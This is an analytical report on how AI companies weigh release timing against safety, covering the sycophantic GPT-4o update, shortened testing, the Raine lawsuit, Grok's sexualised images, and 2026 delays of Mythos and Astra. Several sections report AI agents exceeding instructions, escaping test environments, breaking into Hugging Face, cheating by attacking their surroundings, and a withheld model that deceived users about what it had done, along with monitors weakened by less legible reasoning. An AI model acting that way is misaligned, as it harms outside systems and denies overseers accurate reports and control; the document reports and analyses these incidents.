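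### Would it have been worth waiting?

Delaying an update to a model that already works should cost much less than delaying a new product. Suppose OpenAI could have built a reliable test for sycophancy in two weeks, that the delay would have cost $10 million, and that launching a sycophantic model would cost the company $100 million in repairs and lost trust. Waiting would then have been worthwhile if the testers had more than a 10% chance of being right. Even if OpenAI trusted its users more than its testers, it would have had good reason to check whether the testers were right.

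The release formula can't help a company that has no estimate of the harm. OpenAI had figures on what users liked but none on how sycophancy might affect them, and a company that relies on figures to make a decision can easily treat an unmeasured harm as zero.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing so based on testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models earlier, announce even small updates and publish their known limitations. In training, it planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

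The promise to act on testers' impressions addresses the April mistake most directly, but OpenAI did not say how many testers would have to object or who would decide whether their objection was serious enough.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, nearly 18 months after the update. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety. They also allege that it tested its models too little between releases, and they cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that it wanted users to become dependent. OpenAI has admitted that it released a sycophantic model, but not that it did so to make users dependent.

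### Were a few days of testing enough?

Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported complaints that OpenAI gave testers only days to examine new models. One current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Former staff raised a separate concern that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released.

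OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", according to Outsource Accelerator. When Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly revised Preparedness Framework.

Heidecke did not deny in this reply that testing had become shorter, and the complaints came from several people. But shorter testing is not necessarily worse, since software can run many of the tests much faster than people can. The objection about versions may be more serious, because if the released model differs from the tested one, even a long test does not examine the differences.

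Reporters blamed competition for the shorter tests, and the testers may have heard this from their managers. Nobody has linked the shorter tests to a particular injury. The flattering update doesn't prove that the shorter tests did harm either, because OpenAI blamed a missing test and a bad judgement in its two accounts and didn't mention a lack of time.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing report

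Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, which is a report on what a model can do, how the company tested it and where it falls short. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes this as an apparent breach of public promises. Google had pledged at the White House in 2023 to publish such a report for every major release of a model more powerful than existing ones. It made similar promises through the G7 group of large economies and at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

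Google said on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that the report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published the report or answered questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. It published a model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch.

Kevin Bankston, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that companies that couldn't keep even these promises were clearly releasing models too quickly. His claim goes further than the evidence, because Google may have finished its tests on time and written them up late. But outsiders couldn't check whether it had while people were already using the model. A company that has finished testing should need only a short delay to publish the results, so releasing a model without them saves little time.

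Google was not alone in this. OpenAI had published the report for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing it.

### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. The 24 April update came after his death, so the relevant releases are the original GPT-4o of May 2024 and later versions released before he died.

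The lawsuit claims that OpenAI hurried the original launch to beat Google. According to PPC Land, it alleges that Altman moved the date forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a competing Gemini launch, cutting months of planned safety testing to a week. Tech Policy Press adds that Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who had asked for more time. The Los Angeles Times (2025) quotes the claim that this "made proper safety testing impossible".

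The Washington Post's earlier report supports the claim about the short testing period, but not the alleged reason for the date. OpenAI may have launched one day before Google's event to get ahead of it, or may have chosen the date for other reasons. If the family can prove that Altman moved the launch because of Google, competition would explain the GPT-4o launch better than organisational routine would.

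OpenAI denies responsibility. According to The Decoder, the company said in its court filing that Adam had broken its terms of use and worked around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that the company also said GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release.

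The family would also have to show that better testing could have prevented the death, and more time for testing might not have been enough. According to Tech Policy Press, the family argues in the lawsuit that OpenAI tested its models almost entirely with single, isolated prompts, whereas vulnerable people have long conversations. After the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. GPT-4o could therefore have passed every mental health test and still have been dangerous.

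On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge joined the Raine case with similar lawsuits against OpenAI, despite an objection from one of the plaintiffs' lawyers. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases in all. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen by July and that lawyers expected at least 50. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 on 1 December. The two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, which affects what the families must prove.

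Even if the families lose, the cases could reveal how release decisions were made, because courts can order a company to hand over internal documents. These might include the original schedule for GPT-4o and the messages in which it was changed.

### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less clothing. Grok posted the pictures publicly, and some showed children. Based on a sample, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

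On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's public image tools to paying subscribers. Five days later it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation. California's attorney general and the European Commission opened their own investigations the same month.

xAI had encountered this danger before. In August 2025 it released a "spicy" setting for its video generator, and a journalist soon found that it would produce topless videos of a celebrity. The later scandal may have resulted from a deliberate choice of weak safeguards rather than from hurried testing, since Musk had promoted Grok as less restricted than its rivals. Outsiders can't tell which without xAI's internal records.

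X took more than two weeks to block these edits, while OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering ChatGPT update after four days. One likely reason is that ChatGPT's users complained, whereas many of the people harmed by the Grok edits did not use Grok. The difference is consistent with companies responding faster to harm that drives away customers, but X and OpenAI also differ in many other ways, including how much their leaders object to content restrictions.

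### The five cases compared

The table separates established facts from allegations. The fifth column gives the time until the company first faced criticism, a lawsuit or government action.

| Case | Commercial reason | Warning at the time | Harm | Delay before a cost arrived | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Better user ratings; more daily returns, according to employees | Expert testers had doubts | Flattery and bad advice; nobody has counted injuries from those few days | Days for complaints; nearly 18 months for the states' lawsuits | Users; OpenAI through its reputation and legal costs |
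| OpenAI's shorter tests, 2025 | Competition, according to press reports | Testers complained | None established | Bad publicity within months | OpenAI, through its reputation |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Not established | Google's own public promises | Outsiders could not check the tests for about three weeks | About a week, in criticism | Users and researchers who lacked information; Google through its reputation |
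| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | Beating Google (alleged) | Staff complained about the short testing period | Adam Raine's death; OpenAI disputes its role | 15 months until the family sued | The family; OpenAI through legal costs |
| Grok's image editing, December 2025 | Not established | The earlier topless videos | Sexualised images of women and children | About two weeks until the first country blocked Grok | The people pictured; xAI through lost access to two countries |

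Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't be attributed to the April update alone, because OpenAI withdrew it within days and people used several versions of the model that year.

### The releases nobody counts

These cases became public because somebody complained. If a company tests a model for three days and nothing goes wrong, the testing period rarely makes the news. A collection of failures can therefore make quick releases look dangerous even if speed makes no difference.

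Suppose companies release 100 models, 60 quickly and 40 slowly, and 10% of each group cause visible harm. Six of the ten harmful releases would be quick, but so would 54 of the 90 harmless ones, which is also 60%. Someone who studied only the harmful releases would find that most had followed hurried testing and might wrongly blame the hurry.

After something goes wrong, people are also more likely to ask how long the company tested the model, and employees who had accepted a tight schedule may remember it as reckless. Three of the five cases involve OpenAI, which may be partly because ChatGPT has far more users than most chatbots and OpenAI published its own account of the April failure. A company that explains less, or has fewer users to complain, could have a worse record but attract less attention.

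People may also wrongly conclude that a quick release was harmless, because some harm takes years to appear and some victims never learn that an AI model was involved.

OpenAI withdrew one of its five updates to GPT-4o, but Altman thought more than one was too sycophantic, so the failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. OpenAI hasn't said how often testers felt that the other updates were off. Their doubts in April deserved much more weight if they had complained only about the withdrawn update than if they had complained about all five.

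A fair study would start with a list of all releases over several years, much as the research on drug deadlines started with all approvals. It should include small updates, because OpenAI concluded from the April failure that no launch is small. It should also include models that companies delayed or dropped because of a test, or it would leave out the cases where testing did the most good.

For each release, researchers would need the number of days of testing, the original launch date, any objections from staff and the launches expected from rivals. Ideally they would record this before they knew the outcome. They would then follow every release for the same length of time, search equally hard for harm and adjust for the number of users. They would also have to compare models of similar risk, because companies may spend longest testing the models that worry them most, which could make long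 tests appear to cause harm.

If 10% of slow releases and 20% of quick ones went wrong, a study comparing them would need about 200 of each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Ten products updated as often as GPT-4o would take about eight years to produce that many releases. Researchers could get an answer sooner by studying smaller, more common faults, such as those a company fixes within a week of launch, but a company's record on small faults may not reliably predict its record on disasters.

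## What happened when companies held models back?

In 2026 Anthropic offered one of its models only to selected organisations, and OpenAI delayed one flagship model and withheld the next. The Chinese company Moonshot deliberately made a model worse at hacking before releasing it.

### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of software flaws in a few weeks that the programs' developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old. Anthropic warned that the same skill could make cyberattacks much more frequent and destructive, and that other companies' models would soon have it.

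The company therefore gave defenders a head start. It offered the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use, or up to about $2 million each on average, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, users would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic later sold to everyone, cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output.

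Anthropic also planned a wider release. It would develop safeguards that block the most dangerous answers, try them on a less capable model, and eventually offer models as powerful as Mythos to all its customers. It largely followed this plan. It extended access to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and by June it was selling Fable 5 with safeguards to the public. Most customers therefore waited less than three months for a model of this kind.

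The US government then restricted exports of Fable 5 and the new Claude Mythos 5, which interrupted sales of both. *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations after the government approved. In October, Anthropic replaced the original scheme with a programme that has three levels of access and that any security team can apply to join.

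Anthropic's latest two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, differ only in their safeguards, as the earlier pair did, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the safeguards limit customers. On a test of scientific work, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, because the safeguards interrupted a few of Fable's tasks. Most scientists would hardly notice the difference, but a security researcher would lose much more. With such safeguards, a company can sell nearly all of a model's capabilities to everyone and restrict only the dangerous ones.

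### OpenAI slows Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. Astra, its next flagship model, was not involved. But on 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of cybersecurity capability.

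A Critical model can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build ways to exploit them without human help. No earlier OpenAI model had reached this level. OpenAI announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did with software tools. It also said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

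OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it announced the slowdown. The actual delay could have been longer or shorter than 27 days, because OpenAI had not published a launch date and had already paused some of Astra's training in July. Altman said only that the company had needed "some extra time", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*.

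Before the launch, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with cyberattacks and added monitors that could stop a task if the model seemed to exceed its instructions. OpenAI reports that in tests where people or programs tried to trick the model into helping with an attack, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

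These improvements are large, but they are differences between two models, not between Astra before and after the delay. Some of the gain came from work that OpenAI had started long before August. It is therefore unclear how much safer the extra weeks made Astra.

The version of Astra that OpenAI released behaved better in tests but was harder to check. OpenAI's report on the model described a substantial decline in how well people could monitor its written reasoning, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). The new monitors rely partly on that reasoning.

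The ordinary version of Astra could review and repair code but would not show how an attacker might exploit a flaw. OpenAI gave the more advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first. It warned other customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

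Anthropic initially took a different position, saying in mid-August that a pause would not be necessary as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it too had paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions. It had used the time to add real-time monitoring and better isolate its test environments (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

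### A second pause and a withheld model

On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had again paused training of its latest models. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while searching US government websites, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The direct cause of the pause seems to have been a more recent incident. Earlier in September, a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

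OpenAI paused training for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). If so, the pause began about five days before OpenAI announced it. The company didn't announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks the public may have thought training was still paused. By then OpenAI had tightened its security and cut off internet access during the training of its most advanced models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had also resumed using those models internally.

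During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) cites press reports that the model was more deceptive than earlier versions and did not always tell people what it had or hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had to balance "staying within scope" against "avoiding laziness" when a model meets an obstacle.

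OpenAI went on selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old. It also released two cheaper models that autumn, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). OpenAI therefore held back one model, not the whole 6.1 series.

OpenAI released the next Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after withholding its predecessor. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reported that developers and most paying users could use it on the first day, whereas GPT-6 Astra had gone to selected organisations first. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that OpenAI also cut the price per token by 20%.

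Some early testers complained that the new model got stuck in loops, stopped before finishing or gave confusing answers. According to Keverenge, OpenAI believed some of them had missed last-minute improvements. If OpenAI was still changing the model just before launch, its safety tests may also have covered a slightly different version. Former staff had raised the same concern about OpenAI's earlier releases.

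### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot made its model less capable to make it safer. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, the company said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

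The previous model had scored only 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement by removing the material. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still far better at hacking than the model it replaced.

Moonshot had fewer options than Anthropic or OpenAI because it planned to publish the model's weights, which it did on 4 November. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitors. A safeguard built into the model is harder to remove, though a skilled user could try to train the missing knowledge back in.

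Moonshot doesn't seem to have lost its position in the market because of the change. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), reported that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led all models with published weights on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. But a general index can fail to show losses among customers who wanted the model for security work. Moonshot's choice also made sense only because hacking is a small part of what most customers want. A company that removed knowledge of chemistry to prevent its misuse would probably lose more.

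### What did the delays cost?

The table lists how long Anthropic and OpenAI waited and the known costs of waiting. In all four cases, the company kept its older products on sale.

| Decision | Length | What the company still sold | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting Claude Mythos Preview | Less than three months, until a similar model with safeguards | Older Claude models; Mythos Preview to selected organisations | Up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations |
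| Slowing GPT-6 Astra | 27 days from the announcement | GPT-5.6 Sol and other models | Delayed sales; extra security and monitoring |
| Pausing training in September | 11 days | All released models | Later arrival of future models |
| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra | 50 days, until GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra and cheaper models | Loss of a planned October launch |

Neither company estimated its lost sales when it announced these decisions, though Anthropic's announcement of the Mythos restrictions lists what it gave away. The $100 million figure for free use overstates Anthropic's expense because it is based on the company's prices rather than its computing costs.

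In the most specific outside estimate of OpenAI's costs, experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI's revenue averaged about $36 million a day in 2025, so even the higher figure was less than half a day's sales. The estimate covers only a small part of OpenAI's costs and leaves out staff time, idle computers and any customers who left.

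As a rough illustration, if Astra would have increased OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $250 million a week by 10%, its 27-day delay cost about $100 million in sales, and less in profit. The true figure could easily be several times larger, since OpenAI's revenue has probably grown since 2025, or close to zero if customers were content with the older model.

Some evidence supports the lower figure. Willison (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra the same score as GPT-5.6 Sol on its general intelligence index, five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On a coding index, Astra scored two points higher than its predecessor at about the same cost. Customers who judged the models by these scores would have lost little by waiting. However, OpenAI found much larger gains in its own tests, particularly in cybersecurity, so some customers may have been eager to switch.

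A company can restrict its best model and still grow very quickly. Anthropic announced restrictions on Mythos at the start of the second quarter of 2026, and its revenue more than doubled that quarter. Revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on general sale, but nobody can tell from the company's accounts, because older models, new customers and computing capacity also affected revenue.

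It is harder to say whether OpenAI's delay sent customers to its rivals. By the time Astra launched, OpenAI was releasing models more slowly than its competitors, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, which included the whole August delay. Its growth would probably have sped up if many of OpenAI's customers had moved to Claude, though some may have gone to Google, Meta or cheaper models with published weights. A proper comparison would need OpenAI's weekly sales, which a private company does not have to publish.

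Withholding GPT-6.1 was probably the cheapest of OpenAI's choices. The company still had a new flagship on sale, and a small update that customers had never seen would have added less revenue than a new generation. The decision therefore didn't severely test how much OpenAI would give up for safety.

### Was it really about safety?

The timing suggests that safety was at least part of the reason. In each of OpenAI's cases, an incident or a worrying test result came first, and the company changed its security, its training or the model before continuing. OpenAI also slowed Astra while it was losing ground to competitors. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*).

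OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also required much of this. Once the company could not rule out Critical capability, continuing as before would have broken its published rules while many people were watching. The framework therefore seems to have influenced the decision.

But holding a model back can also be good for business. Anthropic may have been short of computing capacity when it restricted Mythos Preview, and offering the model to about 50 organisations instead of everyone would have kept demand down. The model's high price suggests that it was expensive to run, and later in 2026 Anthropic had to rent costly capacity at short notice.

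But a shortage of computers doesn't explain everything Anthropic did. A company that only wanted to limit demand could have sold the model to anyone willing to pay the high price, instead of giving away up to $100 million worth of use. A shortage may have mattered in April, but it can't explain why Anthropic still restricts Mythos 5.2 while selling the same model with safeguards to everyone.

The restricted release could also win valuable customers. Anthropic's partners included some of the world's largest companies, which tried the model free and would later have to pay for it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access to it through their cloud services. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, too, regarded cybersecurity sales to defenders as a "critical revenue stream" and a priority for its new head of revenue. Limiting the strongest tools to approved buyers makes them harder for criminals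 to use, but it can also turn them into a premium product.

Anthropic still restricts access to Mythos 5.2, but the model costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, 68% less than Mythos Preview. The lower price is modest evidence against the idea that Anthropic restricted access mainly to charge more for an exclusive product. The evidence is only modest because AI companies often cut prices as models become cheaper to run.

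Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for caution could have helped them. A company that announces its model is too dangerous for general sale tells investors that it is careful and that its technology is extremely powerful. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page report on Mythos Preview, its first such report for a model it was not selling commercially. The report gave outsiders useful information about the risks, but it also advertised how much better the model was than its predecessor.

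OpenAI also had to consider whether its staff would stay. Its head of ethics, its former head of safety systems and two other senior safety figures had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. A company that pauses to keep its researchers acts partly out of self-interest, but the pause can still make its models safer.

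These motives are hard to separate because the same decision often served all of them. GPT-6.1 Astra is a good example, because a model that hides what it has done could cause serious harm and would also annoy the businesses that paid for it. The strongest evidence of a sacrifice would be a long delay that protected outsiders, gained the company little publicity and let a competitor take its customers. None of the 2026 cases clearly meets that standard.

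### How much did governments matter?

Government pressure best explains the interruption to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, since Anthropic had already decided to sell both models. Anthropic also discussed Mythos Preview with American officials before announcing it in April, but the company does not describe any order from them to restrict the model.

The American government seems to have had less to do with OpenAI's August decision. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Both companies also had to consider a voluntary federal review whose details were not public. Even without an order, a voluntary process can carry a threat, because the government can restrict exports.

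TechSpot asked whether a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced OpenAI. The Sanders post it reproduced is dated 10 August, three days after OpenAI announced the Astra slowdown and several weeks after the company first paused training, so the post could not have caused either decision. Pressure from Congress might still have made OpenAI more willing to publicise its wider changes on 18 August.

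President Trump opposed slowing down, saying in the week of OpenAI's second pause that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China. OpenAI then withheld GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet him at the White House. The timing may have helped the company look responsible to lawmakers and the press, but there is little sign that Trump asked for the delay.

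### Should the strongest models stay inside the company?

By November, some employees thought that delays would no longer be enough. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many people at the two companies doubted their strongest unreleased models could ever be safe to release. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control in some internal tests. Some employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

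Some employees thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. A third option was to use future models only inside the companies, and perhaps to sell products in fields such as science and mathematics without giving customers direct access to the models.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. Anthropic also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

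Neither reply settled the employees' main concern. OpenAI did not say it would keep its strongest models internal, and Anthropic did not say what evidence would make it stop training one. Both companies left themselves free to release the models later.

Keeping a model for internal use also sacrifices less money than it may appear to. The company loses the revenue from selling the model, but it can still use the model to write code, improve its next model or make discoveries. Outside researchers, however, have fewer chances to find the model's faults.

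Holding a model back does not remove the risk to other people either. Unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Constantin reported that OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks that summer, while the company had deliberately lowered the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. Most involved Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted partners.

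Testers sometimes need to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, so a model can be more dangerous during testing than when customers use it. OpenAI believes that the protections on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but the test did not use them.

The release formula assumes that testing is harmless, and these incidents show how that assumption can mislead. In the original example, a company that pays for all the harm should test for about 23 weeks. If each week of testing also caused an expected $50 million of harm to outsiders, and the company paid for all of it, waiting would cost $150 million a week instead of $100 million, and the best delay would fall to about 19 weeks.

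The company would do better to make its tests safer than to shorten them. If it spent two weeks securing its test environments, and this removed the extra risk, it could then test for the full 23 weeks. Lost profit and expected harm would total about $3.5 billion, compared with $4.3 billion if it tested for 19 weeks without the improvements. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest why a short pause in training can be worthwhile even if it delays the product and leaves the model unchanged.

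## Which internal structures change the decision?

In May 2024, OpenAI staff complained that tests of GPT-4o were rushed, but the company launched the model on schedule. In September 2026, OpenAI researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company held it back, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Far more people were watching OpenAI by then, so the contrast doesn't prove that its internal rules had improved. Such rules can still determine whether an objection delays a launch, because they establish who may stop a release, whether the company can afford to wait, and what happens to people who skip a check.

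### Who can stop a release at Anthropic?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is good enough and how the company responds to it. Anthropic created the post under its first policy in 2023, according to GovAI.

Sharma notes that if Anthropic justifies a release by relying heavily on the claim that its model adds little to the risk other companies already create, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. This extra check makes sense here because a company in a race will find the argument especially tempting. But someone has to judge whether Anthropic is relying on it "heavily", and Sharma asks who makes sure that the company gets the approvals before it goes ahead.

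The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company. They can elect and remove a majority of its directors, according to Anthropic's share prospectus. Since April 2026 they have also been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers, and Anthropic has to brief them regularly.

Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single special share, including votes to elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose. They can't use that share alone to replace the Trust's directors. However, Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. He thinks the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave.

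The founders' votes could work for or against caution. Outside shareholders can't easily punish the founders for missing a revenue target, so the founders can delay a model with less risk to themselves. But if the founders want to launch, the same votes protect them from anyone who objects.

Few shareholders could go to court to enforce the Trust's rules. An investor or group must hold at least 10% of a defined class of voting shares for a year before suing, and keep that stake throughout the case. If Anthropic were worth $1.5 trillion and half of that were in the relevant shares, the stake would cost $75 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders have their own rights to enforce the agreement, so in practice enforcement depends mostly on insiders.

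### Who can stop a release at OpenAI?

When OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for not opposing the change. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the business. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can't sit on the business's board but may attend its meetings.

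When OpenAI's directors make decisions about safety and security, they are allowed to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most valuable human work) benefits all of humanity. In the release formula, this rule removes the company's lost profit from the cost of delay and makes the directors count harm to everyone. They could still decide to release a model, because the public also loses from a delay. In the earlier example, users lose $400 million for each week of delay. A committee that counted this loss and ignored profit would wait about 9 weeks, compared with 7 for a company that counted only its own profit and paid for a fifth of the harm.

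Directors could still consider profit if they believe the mission depends on it. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at the company, agreed under cross-examination that commercial AI products need a great deal of computing power. But she said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). A director who disagreed with her could treat a missed launch as a setback to the mission.

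The trial also produced the best evidence that the committee affects releases. Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review of OpenAI's promises by two advocacy groups, quotes this testimony and adds that the public doesn't know when or why the committee used its power.

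Kolter testified on 12 May, before OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra, so the two delays came earlier. They may have come before the 2025 agreement, which kept an approval right that the committee already had. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respected the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays that managers would accept.

The committee may also be limited in how much it can find out. All its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. But under the agreement, the business must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides.

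However, that board has nearly the same members as the board of the business. The agreement with Delaware gave OpenAI a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who serve only on the nonprofit's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI appointed the second, Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, about six weeks before the deadline. The other nine directors still sit on both boards, according to the advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026).

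The committee's power over releases may also come too late to prevent harm during testing. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed such tests three days later, and the agents went on to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's veto over launches did not prevent the break-in, because the people running the test decided whether to continue.

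### The same dispute at both companies

Suppose that safety staff at each company ask for eight more weeks of tests, and the chief executive wants to launch in a week.

At Anthropic, the staff would need to convince the Responsible Scaling Officer. If they did, the officer and the chief executive, who have the final say, would disagree, and Sharma asks how the company would resolve this. If the chief executive got his way by arguing that rivals' models were just as dangerous, the board or the Trust could refuse approval. If he argued instead that the tests were already good enough, the Trust could ask for an outside review or start replacing directors, though neither would be likely to take effect within a week.

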